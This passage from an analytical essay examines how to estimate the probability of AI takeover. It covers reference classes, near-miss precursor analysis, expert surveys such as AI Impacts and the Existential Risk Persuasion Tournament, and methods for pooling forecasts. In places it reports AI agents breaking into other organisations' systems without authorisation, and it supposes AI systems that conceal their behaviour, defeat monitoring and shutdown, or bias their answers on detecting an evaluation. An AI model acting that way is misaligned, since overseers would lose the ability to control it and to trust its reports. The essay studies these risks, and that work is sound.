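Suppose two models estimate each patient's chance of returning to hospital within 12 weeks. Both match the average return rate in every group anyone has checked, but for 2,000 of the patients the first model predicts 30% and the second predicts 10%. Those 2,000 patients can serve as a reference class. If 560 of them return, the frequency is 28% and the second model is clearly wrong about them. The hospital can correct that model and look for the next group on which the two differ.

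The general procedure applies whenever two models differ by more than a tolerance, ε, on more than a fraction ε of the cases. It splits those cases into two groups according to which model predicts higher, and at least one group contains at least ε/2 of all the cases. In that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is more than ε/2 from the true frequency, whatever that is. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least a fixed amount. The score can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops, and the models then differ by at most ε on all but a fraction ε of the cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that a hospital would need roughly 800 corrections and 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors, to bring two fairly good models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

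This doesn't settle the probability for any one patient. If one model gives Alice a 30% chance of returning and the other gives her 10%, neither model will be shown wrong by whether she returns. The same is true of Ana's and Ben's estimates for takeover, whether or not it happens.

They could build models that predict takeover along with thousands of smaller events, such as whether a given AI system will disobey an instruction in a given test. With enough results, their models would agree about nearly all of these events. But the theorem allows them to disagree by any amount on a small fraction of cases, and takeover could be one of those cases. The theorem also assumes that the data come from the same population as the cases to be predicted, and tests of today's systems are not a random sample of what much more capable systems will do. Ana and Ben could therefore agree about every test and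 still give takeover probabilities of 10% and 0.1%.

### Can near misses serve as data?

Engineers have similarly little data on severe nuclear accidents, which are rare. One method they use is precursor analysis, the study of events that could have led to an accident but didn't. Suppose damage to a reactor's core requires a loss of power, the failure of a backup generator and the failure of an emergency pump. If the power and the generator fail but the pump works, engineers can estimate how likely the pump was to fail in those conditions. That figure is the conditional probability of core damage given the precursor.

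Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate. Suppose that 1,000 years of reactor operation produce one precursor with a conditional probability of 1% and four with 0.1% each. The probabilities sum to 0.014, so the estimated rate is about one accident in 71,000 years of operation, even though no accident has occurred. The method works because the components have good reference classes of their own. Engineers can test thousands of similar pumps, and they know which combinations of failures would damage the core.

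In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation. To treat such incidents as precursors of takeover, Ana would need the probability that each would have led to takeover if events had gone differently. She might say 1 in 1,000 and Ben 1 in 10 million. If both count ten incidents a year, her figure implies 0.01 expected takeovers a year and his 0.000001. The whole difference comes from the conditional probabilities, for which neither has any statistics.

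The safeguards are also harder to analyse than pumps. A system that can get past one safeguard may be able to get past the others for the same reason, so multiplying separate failure rates could greatly understate the risk. A system that can conceal its behaviour might produce few visible near misses, so seeing few would be only weak evidence of safety. Companies also often replace their systems and safeguards, so last year's failure rate may not apply to this year's system.

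Researchers can also extrapolate from small harms to large ones, as they do with asteroids. Freitas-Groff tried this with a public database of AI incidents. Its "critical" category includes events that almost killed many people, but he found at most a few dozen cases in which an AI system killed anyone, and probably fewer than ten. When he fitted curves to the records and extended them to eight billion deaths, the annual probability was higher than the probability for all AI companies since 1982 combined. He attributes this to an accident of curve-fitting and advises great scepticism about all these extrapolations.

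Near misses are more useful for the individual steps. Investigators can record how often an agent gets past a particular safeguard, how long it takes people to notice and whether they can stop it. If people stop 95 of 100 unauthorised agents within an hour, Ana has evidence about how well current monitoring works. She could use it to narrow her interval for a similar incident next year, but it would give her much less reason to narrow her interval for takeover.

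### What the choice of class reveals

If Ben shares Ana's view that three in ten takeovers would kill everybody, he puts the probability of extinction through takeover at 0.03%, while she puts it at 3%. These figures are close to Freitas-Groff's two averages, 0.03% and 3.8%, although the deadlines differ. Ana and Ben could therefore each claim support from the same reference classes, with the same weights.

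Under Kyburg and Teng's third rule, adding another overlapping class either leaves the combined range unchanged or widens it. Ana can narrow the range only by dropping classes or giving them less weight. To do that, she needs a reason beyond the frequencies themselves to think that some similarities matter more than others.

The exercise does make Ana and Ben's disagreement easier to investigate. Freitas-Groff observes that the more people rely on the comparison with humans' effect on animals, the more they should worry about AI. If Ana's estimate depends on that comparison, Ben can ask whether AI systems pursue goals of their own across many situations, as animals do. If Ben's estimate depends on a comparison with earlier inventions, Ana can ask whether people can correct AI systems as reliably as they corrected faulty machines. Experiments and incident records provide evidence on both questions.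 But even if Ben became convinced that AI systems are more like a new species than a machine, the species class would still give figures from 0 to 67%, depending on which species he counted.

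## What have experts said, and can their numbers be checked?

Past cases leave Ana and Ben far apart, so they might turn to people who have studied AI or forecasting for longer. Thousands of them have given probabilities for outcomes that resemble takeover. Their answers don't cluster around one value, and most aren't about takeover itself. If the answers did cluster, Ben would have a reason to move towards that value, provided the experts had some way of knowing.

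### Estimates from 2022 and 2023

The most elaborate exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants as experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers encouraged both accuracy and persuasive explanations. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the AI experts gave a median answer of 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor's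 essay *AI as Normal Technology* quotes the organisers' finding that few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade one another and money at stake.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptical group put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. These figures differ by a factor of 250, but the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

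AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. AI Impacts asked about half of them how likely it was that progress in AI would one day wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities.

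### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 researchers, whose median answer to the same question was 10% and whose mean was 18.3%. The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the respondents give at least 10%. Across all the wordings in the new survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

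Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited had replied. If half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the share of all invitees who would do so could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nonresponse bias a serious weakness of the series. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Grace and colleagues, who had a response rate of 15% in 2023, consider such rates typical of large expert surveys, but a typical rate doesn't rule out bias. The new survey probably also underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample.

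For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues conducted a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated some or all of 24 risks, depending on their expertise. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Without new precautions, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and about 17% for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. With practical, cost-effective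 precautions, the figure for misalignment fell to 9%.

The most recent figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI catastrophe as one in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progress is slow, and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10%. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures are 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. To turn these into an unconditional estimate, an expert would also need probabilities for the two scenarios and for anything in between.

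Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with various statements, but did not ask them for probabilities. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 1%, and that other people exaggerate it, could agree with both. Field also found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. Ana and Ben disagree along similar lines when she compares AI to a new species and he compares it to earlier inventions.

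### Which exercises asked about takeover?

None of these exercises used exactly the definition of takeover given earlier. The table shows how close each of those with numerical answers came.

| Exercise | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Central answer | Does a takeover that most people survive count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | No |
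| 2023 study of opposed groups | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.1% and 25% | Only if it is also an existential catastrophe |
| AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5%, then 10% | Yes, if people lose power severely and permanently |
| Delphi study, 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | About 17% for misalignment | Probably, but so do much smaller disasters |
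| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) | Only if it kills more than 10% of people within five years |

AI Impacts came closest to asking about AI takeover with another wording, which Grace and colleagues gave to 661 researchers in 2023. The question was about extinction or severe disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That covers a takeover that leaves humans alive but powerless, but not a disaster in which people use AI to build a weapon. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. But the question had no deadline, so someone who expected a takeover in the year 2500 should have counted it.

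Ana and Ben need to convert estimates of extinction risk into probabilities of takeover before they can use them. If all the extinction risk came from takeovers and, as Ana thinks, three in ten takeovers killed everybody, the AI experts' 3% would correspond to a 10% probability of takeover and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1.3%. If nearly every takeover killed everybody, the probability of takeover would be only slightly higher than the probability of extinction.

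### How wording and format change the answers

Researchers' answers to AI Impacts' two wordings are inconsistent. If human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, then future AI advances have caused it too, so the narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one. Yet researchers' median estimate was higher for the narrower outcome (10% against 5%), as was their mean (19.4% against 16.2%). The same inconsistency appeared in 2022.

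Each researcher saw only one of the wordings, so no individual contradicted herself. But Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Given the standard deviations they report, the 3.2-point difference between the means has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps mentioning a loss of control made the danger easier to imagine.

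Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked about dates. They asked some researchers how many years it would take for the probability of machines outperforming humans at every task to reach 50%, and others how probable this was within fixed periods, such as 20 or 50 years. They calculated that the probability would reach 50% after 17 years from the first group's answers, and after 34 years from the second group's. Someone whose estimate of the probability of takeover by 2100 depends on when they expect such machines could therefore give a different estimate if they were first asked about dates in a different way.

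The effects can be much larger for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million, and were much lower when the researchers gave examples of low-probability events with their odds. A factor of a million is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. People who see only a scale from 0 to 100% may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while the examples remind them that much smaller probabilities exist. But the examples could also pull their answers too low, and we can't tell from the experiment which format gives the better estimate.

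Grace and colleagues suggest that technical training might make AI researchers less sensitive to such examples. They also found that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and they think these people are unlikely to switch to radically lower ones after seeing more examples. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has confirmed it by repeating the experiment on AI researchers. Ana's and Ben's numbers differ by a factor of 100, which is small compared with an effect of this size.

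Other comparisons differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of format. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience AI Impacts' broad question but offered ranges of probability to choose from. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend, the question contained an extra phrase about "unimpeded" AI development, and more than two years had passed since AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

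The format of the Delphi study may have mattered too. An expert with no idea how harmful a risk would be might divide her 100 points evenly among the five levels, giving catastrophe 20%. With only two levels, "catastrophic" and "less than catastrophic", she would give it 50%. This is the partition problem that affects the principle of indifference. Saeri and colleagues didn't test other numbers of levels, so nobody knows how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is due to the format.

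As a rough comparison, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a single risk a higher probability over a slightly shorter period, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. They also counted damage to rights and democracy, so the difference in format may not fully explain the gap.

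### Disagreement between experts and imprecision within one

The range of expert answers describes a group, so it is different from an imprecise credence, which is one person's state of belief. If AI experts mostly say between 0.25% and 12%, it doesn't follow that Ana should adopt 0.25–12% as her own credence.

A survey that asks for a single probability can't distinguish an expert with a precise credence of 10% from one who picked 10% out of a wide interval. The spread of answers across a panel doesn't show whether its members' credences are imprecise either. If half the members have a precise credence of 0.1% in AI takeover and the other half have a precise credence of 25%, their answers will be far apart even though none of them has an imprecise credence. And if every member has an imprecise credence of 1–30%, they may all write down 10% because the form has room for only one number.

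Experts can also be uncertain without being imprecise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in its experts' forecasts about AI into each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. Each accounted for roughly half of the total. Suppose one expert expects a milestone around 2040 and another expects it around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance within their forecasts is 10² = 100. Their central dates are each 10 years from the average of 2050, so the variance between them is also 100. Both experts may still have a precise credence for every year, so what the paper calls uncertainty within an individual is not imprecision either.

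Disagreement can still be a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a precise credence. Most participants in the 2022 tournament kept their views after months of discussion, which should have brought them closer together if they had disagreed only because they knew different facts. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. This suggests that informed people can interpret the same evidence very differently, which favours an imprecise credence. But it doesn't determine the endpoints of Ana's interval, because the range of forecasts depended on who was on the panel. More superforecasters would have shifted it down, and more members of the concerned group would have shifted it up.

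Agreement does not show that the evidence is good either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. According to the paper, these answers are not independent judgements, because they probably echo published surveys of experts and decisions that developers made during training. The models' 10% therefore adds little or nothing to the experts' 10%. Human experts also influence one another, so the answers of 1,580 researchers may contain much less information than 1,580 independent answers would.

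### Can a track record expose overestimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when experts disagree about rare events, their past forecasts can't show whom to trust, because a forecaster can systematically overestimate small risks without anyone detecting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% for an event with a probability of 1 in a million. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that a 95% chance of detecting the difference would take around 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened) and around a trillion under the Brier score.

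These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G predict different events. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck, because one may happen to get easier events. If they predict the same events, this luck cancels out. They give the same answer and get the same score for every event with a true probability above 1%, so their scores differ only on rarer events.

The calculation for shared events is short. It is arithmetic based on Narayanan and Kapoor's example and does not appear in their essay. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event, where p is below ε. F's expected advantage on that event, using natural logarithms, is

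p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p.

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this comes to ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the difference between their scores on one such event is also about ε/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after n events, her expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations:

n × 0.0025 = 1.645 × √(n × 0.0025), so n = 1.645² / 0.0025 ≈ 1,080.

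About 1,000 forecasts are enough if all the events have true probabilities below 1%. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so the number rises to about 108,000. The same method gives roughly 81,000 forecasts for the Brier score, or about 800 if all the events are rare. These figures are approximate, especially the smaller ones, because only about five in 1,000 of these rare events would happen.

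| Events predicted | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same events, all probabilities | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

A larger error takes even fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is 1 in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If her forecasts were right, the probability of this would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So we can, in principle, detect when someone overestimates small risks.

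The harder problem is finding suitable questions. They have to be about rare events, resolve within a few years, and be similar enough to takeover that skill at answering them would transfer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would give us no reason to believe her. The events should also be largely independent. A forecaster could estimate the probabilities of 1,000 unlikely AI failures in the same year, but if one improvement in monitoring prevented most of them, we would learn much less than from 1,000 independent events.

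The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted to learn whether accuracy in the short run is linked to forecasts of existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that if we trust either group we should trust the superforecasters, because past research found that domain experts make worse forecasts. The results don't favour the AI experts' 3% either, since 38 questions are far too few to test anyone's judgement about rare events.

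The Delphi study's estimates can also be checked in 2030. If each of the 18 higher risks had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, each of the other six had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the probability of no catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%. Five years without a catastrophe would then be evidence that the experts' estimates were too high. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and they didn't ask for the probability that at least one would happen. People could also disagree about whether damage to democracy had reached the catastrophic level. Even if the estimates clearly failed, that would show only that the experts overestimated these catastrophes, most of which would not involve a takeover.

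Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to report numbers that are too high. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of some event is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Under the logarithmic score, she should report the average, about 5%, even though she thinks the chance may be 500 times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median of a forecaster's range might better reflect what she believes. But 5% is the expected chance, which the principal principle requires Ana to adopt as her credence. The scoring rule therefore gives her no reason to exaggerate, although a reader who sees only the 5% might not realise that nearly all of it comes from the 10% hypothesis.

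### Scoring forecasts against one another

Forecasters can't be rewarded for accurate forecasts about 2100 until that year, and nobody could reward them after human extinction. For its long-term questions, the tournament avoided the wait by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Suppose that two groups consider the same question without communicating, and each tries to predict the other's median forecast. If a member of one group believes that the other will study the question carefully and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to do the same. In tests on shorter-term questions, including the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

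As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, this assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict what others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI takeover. More effort may not help if there is little evidence, and forecasters can now start from the tournament's published medians. Suppose everyone on a new panel privately puts the probability of extinction at 5%, but expects the others to repeat the superforecasters' earlier 0.38%. Each of them will get the best score by saying 0.38%, so the panel will seem to agree on a number that none of them believes.

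Asking people to predict other people's answers can also confuse readers. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its current panel, the Institute once asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer, then reported the results as ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after critics pointed this out. A predicted share of answers can be very different from a probability. If Ana is certain that exactly 30% of a panel will one day say that a takeover has begun, her forecast of that share is 30%, but her credence that most of the panel will say so is zero, and neither number is her credence in takeover.

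## How should experts be asked, and how should their answers be combined?

Asking experts for a single number doesn't show whether their credences are precise, but a few more questions could. The method used to combine their answers can change the result by a factor of hundreds.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method that researchers have used in environmental risk assessment and political science. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Each expert first makes her own estimates. The experts then discuss them as a group and revise them individually, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. Because everyone commits to an answer before the discussion, a confident speaker has less influence on the group's starting point.

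For each quantity, an expert gives her best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the real value lies between them. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the stated confidence also makes different experts' intervals comparable. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10% and she is 60% confident that the value lies between 5% and 20%. Stretching each side of her interval by 90/60 gives a rough 90% interval of 2.5–25%. A colleague who gave 2.5–25% with 90% confidence holds much the same view, although his interval is one and a half times as wide as her original one.

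Murray and colleagues use experts' answers in models of particular harms, and have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, 20 groups that each make five attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $3 million of damage per success, would together cause $6 million of damage a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 30, the attempts to eight and the success rate to 3%, the total would more than triple to $21.6 million, although none of the inputs doubled.

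To estimate such changes, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a language model that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to this model could write a particular type of malware. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. Modelling just one type of attack can take up to a month of part-time work.

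Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities he was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, who could draw on knowledge of real cyberattacks. Someone reviewing an estimate of AI takeover would have no such cases to compare it with.

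The protocol asks experts for intervals, but the method doesn't treat these as imprecise credences. Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, partly because calculations with imprecise probabilities can be demanding. Suppose an expert's best guess for the chance of an event is 10%, and she is 88% confident that the chance is between 1% and 30%. A beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 10 fits these answers. It peaks at 10%, but its mean is 2/12, or about 17%. Her credence should equal the expected chance, so it should be about 17% rather than 10%. If AI takeover has no objective chance, it's unclear what 88% confidence in an interval for it would mean, because there is no true value for the interval to contain.

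### What the experts themselves doubt

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One problem it raises is that few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons to give a useful answer. Well-calibrated generalist forecasters might replace these specialists on some questions, but nobody knows whether generalists can judge how much a language model would help with one technical step of an attack. Murray is a co-author, so some of these doubts come from people who build such models.

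More detailed models don't necessarily help. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current models assume no correlations, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the inputs are poor. They also think many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk, because these methods cover a fraction of the possible scenarios.

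Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also tried simulating them. They gave a language model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists and averaged its answers. Estimates based on two benchmarks that test similar skills were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. In a related test, the simulated answers closely matched those of one of the two groups of human experts.

Jackson and colleagues consider some of this work promising but raise several objections. Language models' estimates reflect their training data, vary from model to model and are hard to check without known answers. The method is also circular, because it uses AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems. More capable systems might detect the exercise and bias their answers. Policymakers may distrust the results even if they are accurate. The circularity is especially serious for takeover, because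 the model would be estimating how likely systems like itself are to seize power. Answers from five profiles of one language model are also not independent.

The workshop's participants saw more value in comparing several imperfect models. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage from AI but the same ranking of two precautions by how much damage each would prevent. That ranking could be useful even if neither damage estimate is reliable.

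### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists have already asked experts for probability intervals about changes that nobody has observed in modern times. *Imprecise probabilities of triggering tipping points in the earth system* (Kriegler and Hall, 2006) describes an early stage of this work, a survey of around 50 experts about abrupt changes in the climate. The experts gave probabilities assuming low, medium or high warming, so they didn't have to predict climate policy.

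In a study published in 2009, Kriegler, Hall and their colleagues collected probability intervals from 43 scientists for major changes in five systems: the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño cycle. They combined the intervals to derive lower bounds, which they called conservative, on the probability of triggering at least one of these changes. The bound was 16% for warming of 2–4°C above the 2000 level and 56% for warming of more than 4°C.

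Wide intervals can produce an informative lower bound. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the intervals for three changes are 4–30%, 8–40% and 10–50%. The probability of at least one change is at least 10%, however the three are related, because it can't be lower than the probability of the third alone. If every member of the representor treats the changes as independent, the lower bound rises to 1 − 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90, or about 21%. Without independence, the upper bound is 100%, because the three upper probabilities add up to more than that.

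Ana could use the same reasoning for different routes to takeover, but she would need a defensible lower bound for at least one of them. The climate experts could draw on physical models and records of earlier climates, but they still disagreed about the West Antarctic ice sheet, among other things. PIK suggested that some had given high probabilities because of recent findings that glaciers sped up after ice shelves on the West Antarctic Peninsula broke up. Someone who doubted those estimates could examine the glaciers. It is harder to find an observation that could be used to check estimates of the probability of takeover.

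### Averages, odds and sets

The simplest way to pool the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% from the 2023 study is to take their arithmetic mean, a method also called linear pooling. Another is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean:

√(0.001/0.999 × 0.25/0.75) = 0.0183,

which is a probability of 1.8%. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as logarithmic pooling with equal weights. A third option is to keep both answers in a set. The table also shows what happens if one of the groups changes its answer.

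| Method | Answers of 0.1% and 25% | Lower answer falls to 0.01% | Higher answer rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Set | 0.1% and 25% | 0.01% and 25% | 0.1% and 50% |

The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates hardly depends on whether the sceptics say 0.1% or 0.01%, although one is ten times the other. The geometric mean is sensitive to low estimates as well as high ones, but a single answer of 0% makes it zero.

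*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. One advantage of this method is external Bayesianity, which usually means that people get the same result whether they pool their opinions before or after learning something. Suppose both groups agree that an escape is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. After an escape, the sceptics should move to 0.3% and the concerned group to 50%. The geometric mean of their odds is then equivalent to 5.2%, which is also the result of pooling first and then updating the pooled 1.8%. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, because averaging the updated answers gives 25.1%, while updating the original average of 12.6% gives 30.1%.

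The discrepancy makes sense if Ana thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which. Her credence should then be the arithmetic mean, 12.6%. An escape would be evidence in favour of the concerned group, because they gave it a probability of 45% and the sceptics gave it 30%. She should therefore give the concerned group more weight after an escape, which gives 30.1%. The 25.1% comes from weighting the groups equally again, which ignores this evidence.

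Linear pooling can also make two events dependent when every expert considers them independent. For example, two experts may estimate the probabilities that an AI system's monitoring and its emergency shutdown will fail. Even if both consider the failures independent, the failures can be dependent in the pooled distribution.

| | Monitoring fails | Shutdown fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 60% | 48% |
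| Second expert | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 40% | 26% |

If the failures were independent in the pooled opinion, the probability of both would be 50% × 40% = 20%, but the mean of the experts' answers is 26%. In the pooled opinion, a monitoring failure therefore raises the probability of a shutdown failure from 40% to 52%, although neither expert thinks that one failure is evidence for the other. This makes sense for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust, because a monitoring failure suggests that the pessimist was right. But an engineer who mistook the pooled result for a shared view might look for a technical connection between the safeguards that neither expert believes in. When Murray and colleagues combine estimates, they take all the figures for each simulated outcome from a single expert.

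Logarithmic pooling keeps the two safeguards independent if the organisers apply it to all four combinations of failure and success. The pooled probability that both fail is then 19%. If the organisers ask only whether both will fail, and pool the experts' answers of 48% and 4% directly, the result is 16.4%. Logarithmic pooling therefore depends on how they divide the possibilities, as the principle of indifference does. The arithmetic mean is 26% either way.

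A set that contains only the two experts' probability functions also preserves independence, because the failures are independent under each function. Some philosophers require a set to include every weighted average of its members, which would bring the dependence back. Sets also don't reflect how many people hold each view. If 99 experts said 0.1% and one said 25%, the range would still be 0.1–25%, while the arithmetic mean would be about 0.35%. The range is useful for seeing what the experts think, but if Ana adopted it as her interval, one unusual expert would determine the upper end.

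### Support for, support against and ignorance

Lohn thinks organisers should ask experts more than one question. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Asked how likely a star is on the next roll, you might answer 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so your evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. The three unseen sides might have stars too, so your evidence is compatible with a star to degree 4/6.

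Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility, terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. He represents a person's evidence about a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: support for catastrophe (C), support against it (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or 1 − N. For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

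Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing C by C + N. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both give a probability of 0.25. In the first, the evidence is complete, and Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. In the second, there is hardly any evidence for or against catastrophe, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. A government might reasonably prepare for a known risk in the first case and pay for research in the second.

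The sceptics and the concerned group could even agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] correspond to probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, but Belief is 0.05% in both. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that they do. The concerned group found it significant that more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so they probably differed about both kinds of evidence.

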